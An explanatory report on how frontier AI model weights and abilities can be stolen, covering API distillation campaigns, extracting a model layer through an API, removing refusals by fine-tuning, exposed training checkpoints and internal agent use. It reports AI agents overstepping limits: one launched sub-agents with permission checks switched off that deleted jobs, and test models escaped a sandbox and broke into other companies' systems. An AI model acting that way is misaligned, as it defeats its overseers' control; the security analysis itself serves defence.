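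Running the model is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that the hardest tasks take many steps, so each one requires a lot of computing even after training is complete. The thief also needs software that spreads the model over many chips, and may first have to reconstruct the model's design. Participants in an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, expected the weight file to help with the reconstruction, because it lists the size of each block of numbers and often gives the block a descriptive name.

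A government needs far fewer chips to run a hacking campaign than a company needs to serve millions of customers. It may also be able to rent them. IFP reports that, according to the White House, Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3 on advanced American chips in Thailand, which it used through a cloud service. But running stolen weights on rented chips would be riskier, because the owner might notice.

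The longer a thief needs to get the model running, the more attractive early theft becomes relative to late theft. If the thief needs s months, the advantage falls to G + L − t − s. With a delay of one month, theft at the start of the window gives a four-month advantage and theft on release day gives two months. With a delay of three months, early theft still gives two months but theft on release day gives none, so a thief this slow gains an advantage only by stealing before release.

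The strongest objection is that stealing a model does not teach the thief how to build the next one. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer made the model, unless the developer trained it on internal documents, which the thief could then ask it about. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* therefore rates a company's protection of its weights separately from its protection of its methods. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that developers spend most of their research computing on work other than final training runs, including experiments. A thief cannot learn from the finished model's weights what the developer learned from failed experiments.

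Banerjee adds that a thief who reached the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too. A model that is good at AI research could also supply some of the missing skill, and IFP expects foreign adversaries to prioritize stealing such a model because they could use it to automate training their own. The objection holds for a model that cannot do this, because its thief would have a powerful tool for a few months and then be as far behind as before.

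## What does stealing the weights add once anyone can use the model by API?

Once a model is on sale, a would-be thief can open an account and use it. If an account lets the thief do everything a copy of the weights would, stealing the weights adds nothing, and the developer could move security resources from its released models to its unreleased ones at little risk. If an account allows much less, the weights are still worth stealing after release.

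Several Chinese developers appear to have spent two years collecting the outputs of American models through accounts, which suggests that accounts give a rival much of what it wants. But some thieves want to use the model in secret, retrain it freely or switch off its safeguards, which a customer cannot do.

### Distillation through accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. The company counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers'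 requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The requests indicate what the developers wanted. DeepSeek had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. MiniMax focused on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

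The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The most detailed version came on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. It names six companies, which the agencies say have extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The table lists the allegations against each company, based on the advisory and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

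| Company | Period | American models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering and mathematics; Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation for Qwen |
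| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies reach the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers that host the models, and aggregators that strip out data about the user. They also use "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that get around the restrictions on access from China. Some companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of engineers, and StepFun spread its sessions across a pool of employees' accounts. If a developer blocks one route, software moves the requests to another. Access through these routes is cheap. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research from May 2026 by Zilan Qian of the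 Oxford China Policy Lab, who found transfer stations selling Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price.

The agencies don't estimate how much the companies save, and mention only "significantly shorter AI development timelines and reduced financial expenditures". They dispute DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek allegedly obtained by distillation.

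China rejected the accusations the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called them groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the U.S. government acted against Chinese firms. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

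The commerce ministry defended distillation more than it denied the campaigns, and some American companies also defend distillation. Caixin (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that American developers themselves face lawsuits over training on copyrighted work.

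### How much the copying achieves

Large campaigns almost certainly took place. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and the details of some Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It is less certain how much the copying contributed to the resulting models. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. But the Jamestown Foundation reviewed Chinese research papers that openly describe distillation and judged its role important but "not decisive".

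The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. Some of the data may have gone into later versions, which the agencies do not distinguish from the originals.

The case of Kimi K3 suggests that distillation helps a company that can already build a strong model to finish a better one, but would do much less for a thief with no model of its own. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, promising performance close to Claude Fable 5's at a fraction of the cost. Fable 5 had been on sale for only 37 days. If the agencies are right that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs, those outputs probably shaped only the later stages of training, since pretraining alone takes weeks or months. A few billion tokens would also be a small addition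 to the trillions used to pretrain a frontier model.

To make their models' outputs less useful for copying, many developers show customers only a summary of the reasoning text a model generates while working towards an answer. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models trained on such summaries from commercial frontier models still gained some ability.

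Allouah and colleagues also tested defences that reword a teacher's outputs so that a student learns less from them. Earlier tests had assumed that the student trains on every output equally. When the researchers let the student give more weight to the most useful outputs, its accuracy on mathematics problems rose by roughly half against the best existing defences. A real copier could do at least this much, because the method needs no further access to the teacher. They concluded that "strong distillation remains difficult to stop".

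Hidden reasoning may also leak. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October on a flaw that Xint described in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to help detect distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to an article from Fudan University that cites Bloomberg. This may expose networks of false accounts, but it will do less against a company that buys other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers that method much harder to stop.

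### Why the weights cannot be rebuilt through an API

Someone who copies a model by collecting its outputs gets examples of what it does, but not its weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an API could nevertheless reveal one layer exactly.

Before choosing each token, a language model gives each of the l entries in its vocabulary a score. Its last layer computes these scores by multiplying a shorter list of h internal numbers by an l × h matrix W. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, whatever the prompt. Carlini and colleagues sent more than h random prompts, stacked the lists of scores into a table, and counted how many of the lists were linearly independent. That number is h, the model's width. Standard matrix algebra on the same table then gives W, except for an unknown h × h transformation.

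Commercial APIs showed only the highest few scores, but they let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could work out the rest by adjusting these settings repeatedly. They recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

W is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, it has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 262 million numbers, which is 0.4% of the weights. A thief who wants the rest still has to copy the files. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) notes that major models no longer accept the queries it needed.

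### Better distillation and further training

A thief with the weights can distil the model more efficiently than an API customer can. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most frontier developers withhold these probabilities, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), so their customers have to train a student model on text alone. Someone who runs a stolen copy can read all the probabilities. They can also let the student attempt a problem and have the stolen model score each token of the attempt. As Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains, this is efficient because the student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives it one reward for the whole attempt.

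Alibaba measured the benefit on its own models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The student model initially scored 55.0 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised that to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation from a teacher's token scores, starting from the same student, raised it to 74.4 in 1,800. Thinking Machines reproduced the saving in compute in *On-Policy Distillation*.

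These results compare distillation with reinforcement learning, but a copier without the scores would normally train on the teacher's text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared training on text with training on scores in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*. They fine-tuned a very small Qwen model on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then measured how much of that gain a student could recover from the fine-tuned model.

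| What the student learned from | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| The highest few scores for each token | 12% |
| All the scores | 56% |
| Solutions written by the teacher | 96% |

The written solutions alone were nearly enough, but the test favoured the copier because it involved one narrow skill and the student started from the same base model as the teacher. Exact scores may matter more for traits that rarely surface in the text. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), students trained on scores picked up a teacher's planted quirks much faster than students trained on its text, and the difference was largest for the quirks that appeared least in the training data. But for a well-funded company copying a skill that shows in the answers, the scores mostly save money.

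Being able to train the model further is a bigger advantage. A thief with the weights can keep improving the frontier model itself, whereas a distiller must supply its own base model, and a weaker base limits what the distilled model can learn. OpenAI's long reliance on the GPT-4o base model suggests that a good deal of further work on a stolen base may be worthwhile. Some developers let customers fine-tune models through an API, but the developer keeps the altered model on its own servers and can delete it.

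### Removing refusals

Fine-tuning can also cheaply undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several experiments. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with downloadable weights. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples.

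An attacker does not always need to steal the weights to compromise a model, and using the API can be cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

When customers fine-tune a model by API, the developer can screen the examples they submit, watch how they use the altered model, or stop offering fine-tuning for its most dangerous models. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. These experiments also used models from 2023, whose refusals came largely from training. Developers now rely partly on safeguards outside the weights, as with Fable 5.1, and a thief does not have to remove those safeguards to run a stolen copy without them.

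### Secrecy and reliable access

An army hacking unit that uses an American model through an account sends its requests to an American company, which could learn from them which networks the unit is studying and which flaws it has found. Anthropic has traced accounts to named researchers, which suggests that a false name offers limited protection. With its own copy of the weights, the unit can run the model on a closed network where nobody else sees the prompts.

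A thief running the stolen weights can also trust that the developer isn't secretly degrading the answers. The agencies advise developers to "subtly alter responses" for accounts they suspect of distillation, without telling the account holders. According to SecureWorld, the alterations could include shallower reasoning. The agencies report that Chinese companies already check for such countermeasures, but a customer can never be certain that an answer is the best the model could give. For someone planning a cyberattack, an unnoticed drop in quality could be worse than an open ban.

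Distillation is a partial alternative to stealing the weights, because the student model runs on the copier's own machines. The Jamestown Foundation describes a paper by members of a Chinese military unit who distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code. They found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the student's summaries and GPT-3.5's. For a task this narrow, a military can get most of the benefit in private through distillation. If it needs a frontier model's full range of abilities, its best private alternative to theft is an open-weight model, which trails the frontier by some months.

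Avoiding fees and rate limits is a weaker reason to steal the weights. A thief could run the model without paying for access, as much as its own chips allow, but transfer stations already sell access cheaply, and pools of accounts get around per-customer limits. API access also runs on the developer's chips, so a company short of chips may be better off having Anthropic's data centres generate its training examples and saving its own chips for training. Anthropic points out, however, that using the examples at scale also requires advanced chips.

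### Models with functions held back

The comparison changes again when a developer sells a model but reserves some of its abilities for certain users. On 1 September 2026, shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that only a small group would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

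Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. At this level, a model can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. In a test with 20 serious vulnerabilities, Astra also discovered two previously unknown ones and used them in an attack.

OpenAI trained Astra to be cautious. In one cybersecurity evaluation, it refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals make an ordinary account a poor tool for attackers, and sometimes for defenders too. When OpenAI's test models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, got refusals, and switched to a Chinese open-weight model.

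A thief who copied Astra's weights and removed the refusals could use all of its cyber abilities. Distillation is a poor substitute for theft here, because a student model can't learn from attacks that Astra refuses to write. Astra still complied with 8.5% of the requests, and a persistent customer could collect those answers, but this would give them far less than full use of the model against any target.

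As with Mythos 5.1, stealing the weights would still give a thief functions that the public can't use after release, and release may even make theft easier. If OpenAI serves the public and its selected partners with the same weights, as Anthropic does, then every server that answers ordinary customers also holds the reserved abilities. Release would create more copies to steal without reducing what this kind of thief gains from one. Relaxing security at launch would therefore be a mistake with such a model.

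### Which thieves can manage with an account

API access comes closest to replacing the weights for a commercial developer such as Moonshot, which has its own base model, a skilled team and a use for the other model's answers as training data (distillation). Stolen weights would save it money and let it see the reasoning that American companies hide. But it would have to conceal the theft from customers, investors and foreign governments, whereas it can defend distillation in public, as China's commerce ministry did. API access is a good substitute only if the abilities the developer wants are already sold to the public.

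For most criminals, an API account is probably more useful than the weights. A gang that wants to write convincing phishing emails can buy access for a few dollars and has no data centre to run a frontier model itself. If the model refuses, the gang can try an open-weight model with weaker safeguards. A gang that wants to find new flaws in well-defended systems would gain more from the weights, provided it could run them.

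Intelligence services and armed forces have the most to gain from stealing a released model. They need secrecy, cannot depend on a service that a foreign company may cut off or degrade without telling them, and want the functions that developers hold back. They are also the most likely to have the chips and specialists needed to use a stolen copy. A state laboratory that wants to automate AI research has similar reasons to steal the weights, because using the API would mean sending its unpublished ideas to a competitor.

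These differences determine how much a release protects the developer. In the earlier worked example, a rival developer that needs only an API account gains two months by stealing the model at the start of the window and nothing by stealing it on release day. A military that needs a private copy gains five months at the start and still gains three on release day. If the developer also holds back the functions that the military wants, the release hardly reduces what the military gains from theft.

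## How do training checkpoints expose an unreleased model?

A training run produces hundreds or thousands of saved copies of the model. Engineers send some of them to other machines for testing and further training, and any complete copy of the weights is as useful to a thief as the original.

### Why and how often developers save checkpoints

Thousands of chips work together to train a frontier model. Each processes its share of the data, then all combine their results to update the weights, so one faulty chip can stop the whole run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a model trained on up to 16,000 chips, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. By restarting from a recent checkpoint, Meta lost only the work done since that checkpoint was saved. Developers also return to an earlier checkpoint when the training itself goes wrong,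 for example because of corrupted data.

MLCommons, an industry group that runs computing benchmarks, used Meta's failure rate to estimate how often a developer should save a checkpoint. Assuming about 20 checkpoints between expected failures, it calculated one every 9.3 minutes on 16,000 chips and every 1.5 minutes on 100,000. DeepSeek typically saved every five minutes, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024).

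Many of these checkpoints probably never leave the training machines. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) analysed 85,000 checkpoints that 40 large training runs had written to storage systems made by his employer, VAST Data. He concluded that developers save often to drives inside the training machines and copy a checkpoint to shared storage less often, every 40 minutes in one run of an 800-billion-parameter model. Each machine saves only its own part of the model, which for Llama 3 was at most 4 gigabytes per chip. A thief who stole one machine's drive would therefore have only a fragment of the model, whereas the shared storage holds many complete checkpoints.

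### What a checkpoint contains and how large it is

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses to save its models. A full checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer's data and small records such as the number of completed steps and the position in the training data. The optimizer is the part of the training program that decides how much to change each weight. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps three extra numbers per weight: a more precise copy of the weight, a running average of the recent corrections to it, and a running average of their squares. Each takes 4 bytes, while the weight usually takes 2.

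| Contents, for a model of one trillion parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 terabytes |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| Weights and the optimizer's data | 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 | 14 terabytes |

Lockwood also assumes 14 bytes per parameter. Benchmark figures are a little higher. MLCommons gives 15 terabytes for a model of this size, including 13.2 terabytes of optimizer data, and a slide from OpenSFS (2026) gives 18 terabytes for the same benchmark.

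A thief doesn't need most of the data in a full checkpoint, probably even to train the model further. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes training on Aurora, an American supercomputer. The team restarted training from the weights alone, with the optimizer's data reset, and found no significant difference. It kept only two full checkpoints at a time, overwriting the older one at each save. It also kept permanent weights-only checkpoints, which were one-eighth the size and therefore easier to steal.

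Compressing the weights to 4 bits shrinks the file by another factor of four, which helps a thief get around limits on outgoing data. The compressed model still runs, with some loss of quality, but it is a worse starting point for further training. A thief who takes a full checkpoint also learns a little about the developer's methods. ByteDance's checkpoints, for example, include the learning-rate schedule and a buffer of training data that has not yet been used.

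### Where the copies go

Checkpoints are harder to guard because developers use them for more than recovery. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs loaded a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of chips from the one that had saved it. Over six months, this happened 19,844 times for evaluation, 13,080 times to move between training stages and 1,870 times to resume pretraining. About 95% of these loads therefore gave the weights to a job other than the original pretraining run. The count understates recovery because it excludes restarts on an unchanged set of chips, and it includes image and video models.

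Developers build their software to make such moves easy. *Orbax* (Gaffney, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's library for saving checkpoints, which uses one format for pretraining, post-training, evaluation and everyday use. Each machine writes its own part of the checkpoint, and a shared index records how the parts fit together. A later job can then load the model onto fewer chips and skip the optimizer's data. ByteDance's older method created a separate converted copy for each new arrangement of chips. Both companies' newer systems convert the checkpoint while loading it, so they don't need those extra files.

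Reinforcement learning copies the weights to more machines. In this post-training method, the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the good attempts. A separate group of servers usually generates the attempts, and it needs the new weights after every training step or every few steps. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sends the new weights from the training chips to every server group, each of which holds a complete copy of the model.

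The servers may be on another continent and belong to another company. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its trillion-parameter model Composer 2 this way, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). After every training step, Cursor uploaded the changes in the weights to shared cloud storage. Clusters in the United States and Europe, where its partner Fireworks AI ran the model, downloaded the changes and rebuilt the full weights. Cursor had less to lose than a frontier developer because it had started from Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download.

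Each of Cursor's updates was a few gigabytes, since one training step changes the weights very little. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports shrinking such updates up to about 100-fold without losing information. A security system that watches only for terabyte-sized transfers would therefore miss an update, although an update is useless without the rest of the model.

*ModelLess* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning systems in which the latest weights exist only in the memory of the servers that have received them. A new server copies the weights from one that is already running. A developer that guards only its stored files would leave these copies unprotected.

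The accounts of these systems do not include access lists, so the last column of the table is inferred from each copy's purpose.

| Copy | What it contains | Who can probably read it |
|---|---|---|
| Drives inside the training machines | Fragments of the newest model | The training program and the cluster's administrators |
| Shared storage | Complete models from many dates | Storage administrators and any person or job with permission for the folder |
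| Evaluation jobs | Complete weights | Whoever starts the job, if it loads the weights itself |
| Post-training branches | Complete, altered models | The team working on each branch |
| Reinforcement-learning servers | The newest complete model, in memory | The servers' operators, who may work for a partner |
| Other sites | Complete models | Local administrators, and perhaps the cloud company that owns the machines |
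| Long-term storage | Old complete models | Often the same people and jobs as before |

Developers can reduce this access without doing less testing. Instead of loading the weights itself, an evaluation job can send questions to a server that holds the model, so the person who starts the job sees only the answers. Cursor evaluated Composer 2 on dedicated servers of this kind. None of these accounts comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose arrangements may be stricter.

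### RAND's attack categories

RAND groups 38 ways to steal weights into nine categories. The category that fits checkpoints best is bypassing the main security system. It includes extra copies that the security team has not protected or does not know about, and RAND gives forgotten training checkpoints and researchers' "temporary" copies as examples. Simple mistakes in setting permissions also belong to this category. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, enough to hold the 16-bit weights of 19 models with a trillion parameters each, through an access token that covered more files than intended.

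An attacker can also get checkpoints with stolen credentials, because shared storage lets any account with the right permission read the files, no matter who is using it. Every evaluation or post-training job that loads weights directly needs such an account, so the number of accounts worth stealing grows with the number of jobs.

RAND's AI-specific category includes flaws in the software used to train and run models. RAND considers this software less secure than most engineers are used to, because it changes quickly and depends on a lot of outside code. In one case, attackers inserted a malicious component into a prerelease version of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. The category also covers copying a model through its answers, which is mainly a risk once the model has many users.

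Supply-chain attacks go through the companies that provide storage, chips, software or computing. A supplier can learn something about a model without opening its files. Lockwood used checkpoint sizes to estimate the parameter counts of the models in his study to within about 15%. He wanted to help customers plan their storage, but a spy at a supplier could use the same checkpoint traffic to see that a much larger model was in training.

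Physical theft matters mostly for discarded or badly guarded drives, and RAND cites several companies that failed to erase theirs. Bribery and extortion are risks wherever staff can read the weights. The other three categories (running unauthorised code, breaking access controls, and tapping or infiltrating networks) apply to training systems much as they do to other computers.

RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. An attacker needs only one poorly guarded copy to steal the model, however well the developer protects the rest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* calls checkpoints "a portable copy of the model" and finds that current standards do not sufficiently cover access to them.

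### Valuable checkpoints and forgotten ones

Most checkpoints are not worth stealing separately because they are almost identical to those saved a few minutes earlier or later. The main exceptions are the latest post-trained version, which is valuable to a thief who wants to use the model immediately, and the base model from the end of pretraining, which is valuable to a rival developer.

A checkpoint's age is a poor guide to its value. The base model may be months old by the time the company releases a product built on it, and later models may use it too, as later OpenAI models did with GPT-4o. But developers may store files by age. ByteDance moves checkpoints to slower, cheaper drives once they have gone unchanged for long enough. Under such a rule, a finished base model would go into long-term storage with thousands of worthless files, even while several teams were still building on it.

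ByteDance keeps all of its checkpoints so that it can trace what happened in a training run. Wan and colleagues found that evaluation jobs usually download a new checkpoint soon after it appears, and that hardly anyone opens it afterwards unless something goes wrong. Checkpoints keep the same addresses when they move to slower drives, which is convenient for researchers but means that an old script or account may still reach them unless someone has removed its permission.

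A large developer may have enough storage to keep every checkpoint from a training run. If a trillion-parameter model trains for 90 days and sends a checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes, the run produces 3,240 checkpoints. They take up about 45 petabytes in full, or 6.5 petabytes as 16-bit weights alone (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Meta's storage system for Llama 3 had a capacity of 240 petabytes. Unless the developer has a rule for deleting old checkpoints, they can easily remain in storage after the project ends and the people who knew what they were have left.

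### Are there more copies before or after release?

No public count shows whether a frontier model has more copies before or after release. ByteDance's figures come closest, but they measure how often jobs loaded checkpoints, not how many copies existed, and they do not separate released models from unreleased ones.

The number of copies of the model in server memory almost certainly rises at release, because the developer then serves many more users. At 2 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 of the 80-gigabyte chips that Meta used for Llama 3, so 10,000 of these chips could hold up to 400 copies. Developers spread their public servers over several regions and often over cloud partners' data centres. But large reinforcement-learning runs before release also need many servers, so the increase may be smaller than it seems.

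RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* presents deployment as more exposed than development. It calls release a move from "controlled development to real-world use" and warns that connections to outside networks make deployed models prime targets. It gives no figures for either stage.

Development is often less controlled than public deployment. Thiergart's remark in *Security* about weights on researchers' laptops concerned leading AI companies. Researchers also change their software constantly, and Cursor could replace code in a training job while the job was running. A developer can restrict and monitor a public server much more tightly than a cluster where researchers try something new every day, because the server has a simpler task and no customer needs to read the weights.

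More people and programs can probably read a model's weights directly before release than after, even though the model probably has more copies after release. The claim about access is based on how these systems work, since nobody has published a measurement.

Checkpoints, post-training branches and researchers' own files also remain after release until someone deletes them, and the company may keep using them to build the next version. A developer that secures its public servers but neglects its old research storage leaves the released model exposed. If the next model starts from the same base, that storage also holds part of an unreleased model.

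## How does use inside the company expose an unreleased model?

Before a model's release, the developer's staff are its main users. They increasingly hand work to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by running commands and operating other software. Staff and agents need to connect to the servers that run the model, and some can also reach training code, research results or the weights.

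### What models do inside the company

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define an internally deployed model by the work it does: AI research, engineering, producing training data, testing models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that train and run models. Unlike Stix and colleagues, they include models that the company also sells, because a released model can do the same sensitive work.

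Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes heavy internal use of Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, for research, model training, security and safeguards, in some settings without a human operator. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's researchers have used the company's coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug Codex's own training.

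Agents have also gained more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company's engineers routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service. They would have refused to do so a year earlier.

Human checks on these agents are often loose. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, usually asks an employee for approval before running a command the employee has not already allowed. Anthropic considers this check weak even against harmful commands with simple disguises, because nearly all commands are harmless, so people stop reading them carefully. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically. Some autonomous agents run in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to other systems, but others do not. An intruder who takes over an engineer's computer may therefore also gain control of agents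 that can act with that engineer's permissions.

Anthropic disclosed an accident involving its internal use of AI in its August 2026 risk report. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company discovered the agents because of the damage, and would have had much less reason to look if they had copied files instead.

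A model can also be an insider risk itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of a closed environment and broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic's February report lists a model copying itself out of the company as one way sabotage could lead to catastrophe, although the company rated the overall risk of sabotage as very low.

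### The kinds of internal model

A developer's internal servers hold other models besides its next product. The table builds on a list in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models. The last column is inferred from each model's purpose.

| Kind of model | What the developer uses it for | Why a thief might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier model | Coding, research and producing training data | It has abilities that nobody can buy |
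| Infrastructure model | Internal work such as AI research or monitoring other models | It may reveal the developer's methods or the weaknesses of its monitoring |
| Helpful-only model | Safety tests and research | It has no trained refusals to remove |
| Model organism, which researchers have trained to misbehave | Studying faults such as cheating on tasks or hiding abilities | It could help someone plant similar faults in another model |
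| Permissive model for dual-use fields, where the same knowledge serves defence and attack | Work by vetted specialists, for example in cybersecurity | It refuses less and may have extra skills |
| Maliciously fine-tuned model | Finding out how dangerous a model could become after release | The developer has already trained it for dangerous work |

A thief gains more from a model with extra skills than from one that merely refuses less, because fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Cyber to be better at cybersecurity as well as less restricted, but it trained GPT-5.5 Cyber mainly to refuse less. A thief who already had the ordinary GPT-5.5 would therefore gain little from GPT-5.5 Cyber. A maliciously fine-tuned model could save a thief much more work, especially in biology, where good training data may be hard to find.

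Model organisms are probably the least attractive to a thief. A model that cheats or hides its abilities isn't useful for most purposes, and researchers can study such behaviour in small models. But if the researchers started from a frontier model, the thief still gets most of that model's abilities and may be able to remove the fault with more training.

### Anthropic's published inventory

The inventory in Anthropic's February report sorts the models that the company runs for customers and for itself into eight categories. Three are the main commercial models of the time (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), one covers older commercial models, and the other four are less familiar.

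| Category | Use | Evaluation of the models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | National security work on classified Amazon clouds, by users with at least a Secret clearance | Anthropic evaluated the version based on Sonnet 4.5; it lists the others as unknown |
| Other fine-tuned models | Limited use, with Haiku 4.5 as the most capable base | None |
| Internal models | Research and narrow tasks, such as producing training data | Anthropic discusses only the most relevant one |
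| Small models for narrow purposes | Tasks such as detecting misuse | None |

The inventory does not give the number of models in each category or where their weights are. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that the inventory also seems to count internal variants of Opus 4.6 under the commercial model's name, even if Anthropic never meant to release them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many helpful-only copies of the company's best model existed.

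Anthropic's statement that no internal model was more capable than Opus 4.6 went out of date that same month, when its staff got an early version of Mythos Preview. By August, the company had disclosed another unreleased model, which it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agents and data generation. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions" that it does not intend to release.

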